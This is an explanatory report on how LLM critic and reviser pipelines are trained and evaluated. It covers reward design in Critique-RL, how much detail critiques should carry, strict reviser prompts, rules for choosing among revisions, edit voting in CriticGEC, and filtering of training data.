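Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, address a different flaw in outcome rewards. They work on mathematics problems with known answers, and began by testing three rewards based only on whether the draft and the revision were right:

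| Draft → revision | Final answer | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It protected right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The two rewards behave alike because, for any draft, they differ only by a constant. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled right ones, which is consistent with its smaller penalty for spoiling a right answer (0.2, compared with 1 under the others).

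In each case, the critic became better at judging either right drafts or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training in two. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the draft is right. In the second, the reward is

r = (1 if the revision is right, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict on the draft is right, otherwise 0)

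with a penalty for moving too far from the critic that the first stage produced.

With Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH dataset, 36.9% of the drafts were right. Revision raised this to 46.1% with a critic trained on outcomes alone and to 48.6% with Critique-RL. The two critics differed much more in how accurately they judged the drafts, at 69.3% and 82.8%. Skipping Critique-RL's first stage lowered the final accuracy by 1 point, so most of the benefit does not depend on having two stages. Some of the improvement over the drafts may also come from giving the reviser a second attempt.

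*ReCrit* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, reports a larger effect from treating right and wrong drafts separately. The gain was 0.11 points before training, 0.17 after training with a reward for the final answer alone, and 4.21 after training with separate rewards for repairing, preserving, damaging and failing to fix an answer.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, apply the two-stage idea to web pages, where a browser can test each requirement. Their critic first learns to predict which requirements a page meets. After 15 updates, the reward also includes the average improvement over three revisions. They compared this schedule with simpler ones on two benchmarks:

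| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critique step | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

The two-stage schedule did best on both benchmarks, but on WebRise it beat training without critique by only 1.5 points. A critic trained only on improvement did worse on that benchmark than no critic.

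Critique-RL and TAIScore both grade the critique as well as the result, but they need different evidence. Critique-RL checks the critique's verdict against a known answer, so it does not rely on a judge's opinion, but it cannot be used for a short story, which has no such answer. Critique-RL also does not check whether the revision follows the critique. Xi and colleagues had already trained their reviser to follow critiques faithfully, and an ordinary reviser may not. TAIScore checks whether the revision follows the critique and works for open-ended writing, but every part of it depends on a judge model.

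Critique-RL and TAIScore also treat sound drafts differently. Under Critique-RL, a critic earns the full reward when it approves a correct answer and the reviser leaves that answer unchanged. The TAIScore instructions reserve high scores for critiques that identify important faults and lead to improvement, so a critic has little reason to say that a draft needs no changes. Anyone training a critic with TAIScore should include some sound drafts and reward the critic separately for approving them.

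## Getting revisions to follow critiques and choosing which to keep

Training a critic by reward takes thousands of scored revisions. An operator can also change the rest of the pipeline: how the critic writes, what the reviser's prompt asks for, which revisions to keep, and which examples to use as training data. Researchers have tested some of these options, while others are only advice:

| Step | Option | Evidence |
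|---|---|---|
| Writing the critique | Find the faulty sentences first, then criticise only those | Tested on summaries |
| Writing the critique | Leave out supporting detail | Tested on translations |
| Instructing the reviser | Allow only the changes that the critique lists | In use, but not tested against a general instruction |
| Choosing a revision | Keep the one closest in meaning to the critique | Worked in a small test, failed in a larger one |
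| Choosing edits | Keep those that most critiques lead to | Tested on Chinese grammar correction |
| Filtering training data | Keep revisions with correct results | Tested on a number puzzle |
| Filtering training data | Sort by adherence and improvement | Advice only |

### Finding faults before criticising them

Most critics have to decide whether anything is wrong and also describe it. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa and colleagues gave the first job to a separate model. Their task was to remove statements from a summary that the source document does not support, in three steps:

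1. A small model called MiniCheck compares each sentence of the summary with the document and flags the unsupported ones. If it flags none, the summary stays as it is.
2. A critic comments on each flagged sentence, identifying the faulty words, explaining the error and suggesting a fix.
3. A reviser receives all the comments together, with an instruction to edit as little as possible.

The researchers read 50 revisions by each of three revisers to measure how closely they followed the critiques. On average, GPT-4 carried out 92% of the points in its critiques, a Llama 3 8B model trained for the job carried out 96%, and a Llama 2 7B model with the same training carried out 69%. These figures cover only the three-step method, so they don't show that separating the steps made revisions follow critiques more closely.

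Comparing the results shows that the critique added something to detection. The table gives the percentage-point rise in the share of summaries that MiniCheck judged correct. In every case, MiniCheck first flagged the faulty summaries.

| Model | Interviews, no critique | Interviews, with critique | Other documents, no critique | Other documents, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.2 | 19.9 | 5.5 | 22.8 |
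| Llama 3 8B, trained | 7.5 | 22.1 | 4.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 8.2 | 19.1 | 5.9 | 21.3 |

MiniCheck both detected the faults and scored the revisions, so the scores favour revisions that happen to satisfy MiniCheck. GPT-4 also rated factual consistency from 1 to 5, with less clear results. On the interviews, Llama 3's revisions raised the rating by 0.33 with a critique and 0.19 without one. On the other documents, they raised it by 0.04 with a critique and 0.08 without one.

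Small critics needed the separate detector. Without it, the trained Llama critics missed the error in 99% of the sentences where people had explained one, compared with 36% with it. GPT-4 did better without the detector, missing 18% rather than 38%, because with the detector the critic comments only on flagged sentences. An operator with a strong critic should therefore test the pipeline with and without the detector.

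### How much detail to include

In the same study, critiques that only marked the faulty words raised GPT-4's rating of the interview summaries by 0.19, while critiques that also gave a reason and a fix raised it by 0.39.

But extra explanation can also do harm. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven open models translate sentences from British and German parliamentary records. The models also scored and commented on the translations, and each translator then revised its work using the comments. For 29,400 of these comments, another model wrote versions with less or more supporting detail, and was told to keep the score, main issue and recommendation the same.

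One comment on a translation of a German sentence about heart disease praised it for conveying the main idea, explained how two phrases departed from the German, and justified a score of 75 out of 100. The low-detail version gave the score, identified the two inaccurate meanings and recommended revising those phrases. The high-detail version kept the praise, the explanations and the justification. On average, low-detail comments were 45% as long as the originals, and high-detail comments were about the same length.

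An automatic metric of translation quality gave these mean scores. The first two rows cover all the translations, and the last two cover the subset with rewritten comments:

| Translation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Unrevised | 83.46 |
| Revised with the original comments | 82.13 |
| Revised with low-detail comments | 83.30 |
| Revised with high-detail comments | 80.67 |

Low-detail comments did better than more detailed ones in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction, and a second metric gave the same result on a smaller sample. But translations revised with low-detail comments still scored no higher on average than unrevised ones, so the comparison shows only that these comments did less damage. When the models revised without comments, scores rose by 0.39 on a sample of 2,700 translations, so an operator with a similar pipeline might do best to leave the comments out.

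The comparison also doesn't show that the translators followed short comments more closely. The metric scored the translations, not how closely they followed the comments, and a translator that changed less would also have done less damage. Liu and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of less detail from the effects of shorter text or of wording closer to a plain instruction. Model judges checked 84 rewritten comments and found that 81 kept the main issue, but only 70 met a strict standard for preserving the original judgement. In a separate sample where the evaluators wrote both kinds of comment directly, translations revised with low-detail comments scored 1.15 points higher, compared with 2.63 in the main experiment.

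These results can fit with those on summaries, because the low-detail comments still identified the fault and recommended a change. They mostly left out praise, qualifications and repetition. A sensible default is to give only the location of each fault, a brief reason and a fix, though neither study tested exactly that format.

### Restricting the reviser to the critique

*Beyond Preferences* uses one of the strictest reviser prompts. The reviser receives the user's request, the original answer, and a critique made up of a rationale and a list of required changes. Its instructions are to improve the answer "using ONLY the specific critique below", but also to make it safe, short and clear.

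A general instruction lets the reviser choose what to change. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, the prompt for revising without feedback is an instruction to write "an improved summary that is better than the initial summary". The prompt for revising with feedback combines a general instruction to write a better summary that is coherent, accurate and concise with an instruction to treat incorporating the feedback as most important.

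The strict prompt's list of required changes is likely to be easy to check point by point, and a reviser that keeps to the list should make fewer unrequested edits. But *Beyond Preferences* uses the prompt only to produce training data and doesn't compare it with a general instruction. An operator could compare the two by giving one reviser the same drafts and critiques under both prompts, then counting the requests carried out, the unrequested edits and the requirements broken. Before doing so, the operator should remove the strict prompt's extra demands for safety and brevity, since they allow changes outside the list.

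Restricting the reviser also loses improvements it could make without feedback. When Scheurer and colleagues had a model revise summaries without feedback, people preferred the revisions to the drafts 59.4% of the time.

A prompt may not be enough to keep a reviser within its instructions, either. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested five research agents on revising long reports. When the feedback asked for one missing piece of content, the agents supplied it 90% to 94% of the time, but 24% to 39% of the criteria the report had already covered lost marks. After requests about layout, which should leave the content alone, 14% to 28% of those criteria lost marks. Neither extensive prompt engineering nor a separate agent for revision solved the problem. An operator could have the reviser return a list of edits for a program to apply, which would leave every other passage untouched, though the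 study's results do not cover this approach.

### The cost of strict obedience

A reviser that makes every listed change also makes the mistaken ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested how much a bad critique can hurt. A small model, Phi-4-mini, criticised answers by the larger Phi-4, which then revised them. The researchers looked for critiques after which a right answer had become wrong, and reused them with the model's other drafts for the same question. They did the same with critiques after which a wrong answer had become right. The table shows how often at least one of four final answers was right:

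| Critique | GPQA (science questions) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None, four independent answers | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| A separate critique for each draft | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| One helpful critique for all four drafts | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| One harmful critique for all four drafts | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, the model did worse with harmful critiques than with no critique. On IFEval, it did better even with harmful critiques, perhaps because a second pass catches simple slips, but the study didn't test this by having the model revise without a critique. The researchers chose the critiques by their results, so luck accounts for some of the difference between helpful and harmful ones.

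Whether strictness pays depends on the critic. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests are sound. A reviser with some discretion carries out 75% of the sound requests and 25% of the mistaken ones, while a strict reviser carries out 95% of both. Strictness then adds 16 good changes and 14 bad ones, which is a poor trade if a bad change does much more harm than a good one does good. If 95 of the 100 requests are sound, the same rates add 19 good changes and only three or four bad ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

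A strict prompt therefore suits a critic that an operator has already found accurate. With a less reliable critic, the prompt could let the reviser decline a request if it gives a specific reason, which the pipeline could send to a person or a second critic. This compromise is also untested.

### Keeping the revision closest to the feedback

Instead of trying to get one good revision, an operator can sample several and choose among them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* did this in 2022 with summaries of Reddit posts. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on each draft, and a model wrote 20 revisions. A second model turned the feedback and each revision into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If f is the embedding of the feedback and r that of a revision, then

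similarity = (f · r) / (|f| |r|)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The method keeps the revision with the highest similarity, on the theory that feedback often describes what a better text would contain.

People preferred the chosen revisions to the drafts 67% of the time. The chosen revisions incorporated at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without it. The researchers also tested revisions picked at random from the 20 and concluded that the feedback and the selection rule both mattered, though they used only 100 posts.

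The rule has a weakness when feedback asks for something to be removed. In one example, the feedback asks for the word "committed" to be removed from a summary about a "committed boyfriend". A revision that keeps the word has more in common with the feedback, so the rule could favour it over one that removes the word.

The same group tested the rule again in 2023, with feedback from many hired annotators and five revisions per draft. They measured how often people ranked the chosen revision above a random one:

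| Rule for choosing | Better than a random revision |
|---|---|
| Closest to the feedback | 48.3% |
| Most likely to have incorporated the feedback, according to a model | 56.0% |
| Longest | 65.0% |

Choosing the revision closest to the feedback did no better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues think this method worked earlier because the researchers' own feedback tended to describe the ideal summary, while the annotators' feedback was more varied.

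The last row shows that people liked the revisions chosen for being longest more than those chosen by asking a model which one had used the feedback. The summaries had a limit of 48 tokens, so longer ones may just have had room for more of the story. This doesn't show that the longest revisions followed the feedback best, but if a selection rule does no better than choosing the longest revision, there is little evidence that it improves quality.

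Choosing with a model did improve adherence. People checked whether each revision dealt with the most important point in the feedback:

| Revision | Dealt with the main point | Preferred to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| With feedback, random choice | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| With feedback, chosen by a model | 57.4% | 69.1% |

Choosing among revisions raised adherence by about 8 points but required generating five revisions instead of one. A more direct rule, offered here as advice, would be to check whether each revision carries out each request, discard any revision that breaks a requirement the draft met, and keep the one that carries out the most requests.

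### Keeping edits that most critiques support

Selecting a whole revision means accepting its bad edits along with the good ones. Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGEC*, select individual edits instead. Their system corrects grammar in Chinese sentences. A critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and the reviser writes one revision from each. A program then breaks each revision into insertions, deletions and replacements of characters. If N is the number of critiques and n(e) is the number of revisions that contain edit e, the rule is

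keep e if n(e) > N/2

The program applies the surviving edits to the draft. With four critiques, an edit needs at least three votes.

The rule removes erratic suggestions. If the revisions are independent, a bad edit that turns up in 30% of them gets three or more votes out of four only about 8% of the time, while a good edit that turns up in 80% is kept 82% of the time. But a good edit that turns up in half of them is kept only 31% of the time, so voting can lose corrections of faults that are hard to spot. It also can't remove a mistake that the critic makes consistently.

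The results with Qwen3-8B as the reviser show the same trade. Precision is the share of the edits that were correct, recall is the share of the necessary edits that the system made, and F0.5 combines them with more weight on precision:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 22.7 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 45 |
| One critique | 47.6 | 42.2 | 46.4 | Not given |
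| Four critiques with voting | 54.8 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 294 |
| Up to four rounds, one critique each | 53.0 | 43.7 | 50.8 | 144 |
| Rounds and voting together | 57.4 | 42.5 | 53.6 | 446 |

Voting raised F0.5 by 4.6 points over a single critique. Repeated rounds raised it nearly as much with half the tokens, so they are the better choice if token use matters and missed errors are as bad as wrong edits. With a reviser already trained on grammar correction, voting added only 1.7 points.

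Most of the improvement over the draft came from the critic, which Chang and colleagues had trained on 253,223 critiques drawn partly from the training half of the benchmark used in the test. A Qwen3-8B critic without this training lowered the score from 19.0 to 15.9.

The rule only counts edits as matching if they are identical in type, position and content. This suits grammar, where most faults have few good corrections. But four revisions of a letter might all add the same warning in different words, and none of the additions would get a second vote. For prose, an operator could instead sample several critiques and pass on only the requests that most of them contain. This extension is plausible, but Chang and colleagues did not test it.

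### Filtering training data by results

Mistakes do more harm when the revisions become training data. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model trained on its own unfiltered revisions solved 52.9% of problems in Countdown, a number puzzle, fewer than it had solved on its first attempts before training. Training on only the correct revisions raised this to 63.0%.

Other researchers use the result of a revision to filter critiques. Chang and colleagues kept a critique only if the revision made with it exactly matched the reference correction. Two annotators read 200 of the surviving examples and judged the suggestions valid 95% of the time. *MMC* (2025), a study of reasoning about images, uses a looser filter. A model revises each wrong answer ten times with the same critique, and the critique stays if at least three of the revisions are correct.

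A filter based only on results can keep a useless critique. If the reviser would fix an answer 30% of the time without help, an empty critique has about a 62% chance of passing the three-in-ten test. For an answer it would fix 10% of the time, the chance is 7%. Subtracting the success rate of direct revision would correct for this.

In their weak-critic study, Jin and colleagues add a second check for the same reason. They keep a critique only if the revision is correct and a judge finds the critique relevant and useful. However, the judge sees the question, the draft and the critique but not the revision, so this check can't detect whether the reviser followed the critique.

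### Sorting a batch by adherence and improvement

A fuller filter would use both measurements, sorting revisions into four groups by whether they followed the critique and whether they were better than the draft. In an invented example, the housing association has eight letters to tenants. A revision counts as following the critique if it carries out at least three quarters of the requests, and as better if it scores at least one point higher out of 10 than the draft and still meets every requirement the draft met.

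| Letter | Requests carried out | Draft → revision | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent increase | 3 of 3 | 5 → 8 | Followed, better |
| Lift repair | 4 of 4 | 6 → 8 | Followed, better |
| Parking permits | 2 of 2 | 7 → 5 | Followed, not better |
| Fire doors | 3 of 4 | 6 → 6 | Followed, not better |
| Bin collection | 0 of 3 | 5 → 7 | Not followed, better |
| Boiler check | 1 of 4 | 4 → 7 | Not followed, better |
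| Noise complaint | 0 of 2 | 6 → 6 | Not followed, not better |
| Deposit refund | 1 of 3 | 8 → 6 | Not followed, not better |

What to do with each group depends on which model the association wants to train:

| Group | Training a model to write letters | Training a reviser | Training a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed, better | Keep the revision | Keep the whole example | Keep the critique |
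| Followed, not better | Drop the revision | Drop it | Check the critique; if it is wrong, use it as a bad example |
| Not followed, better | Keep the revision without its critique | Drop it | Give the critique no credit |
| Not followed, not better | Drop the revision | If the critique is sound, try again | Check the critique before judging it |

A simple filter would mishandle the bin and boiler letters. A model learning to write letters never receives the critique, so a strict adherence filter would discard two good letters for a flaw that doesn't affect that model's training. In a reviser's training data, though, the same letters would reward ignoring the critique. Since the critique doesn't explain their higher scores, someone should also check that the judge wasn't just rewarding length or polish.

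The two letters that followed their critiques without improving need different treatment. If the parking critique wrongly called for a threat of fines and the reviser added one, the critic is at fault. If the fire-door critique was sound but the reviser deleted the emergency number while following it, the critique is still a good example for the critic, and the association can ask for another revision.

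The deposit letter scored 8 before the critique. If a person agrees that it was sound, the draft can go into the training data, along with an example that trains the critic to leave such an answer alone.

The letter-writing model gets five examples from this batch, counting the deposit draft, but the reviser gets only two. The association could recover the bin and boiler letters for the reviser by having a critic write new critiques that request the changes the revisions made. A person should check that each new request follows from the draft and the task, since a critic who has seen the revision may request things that no critic could have known to ask for otherwise. The studies above support filtering by results, but they test neither this recovery step nor the four-way sort, so the association should first try training on a small batch with and without them.
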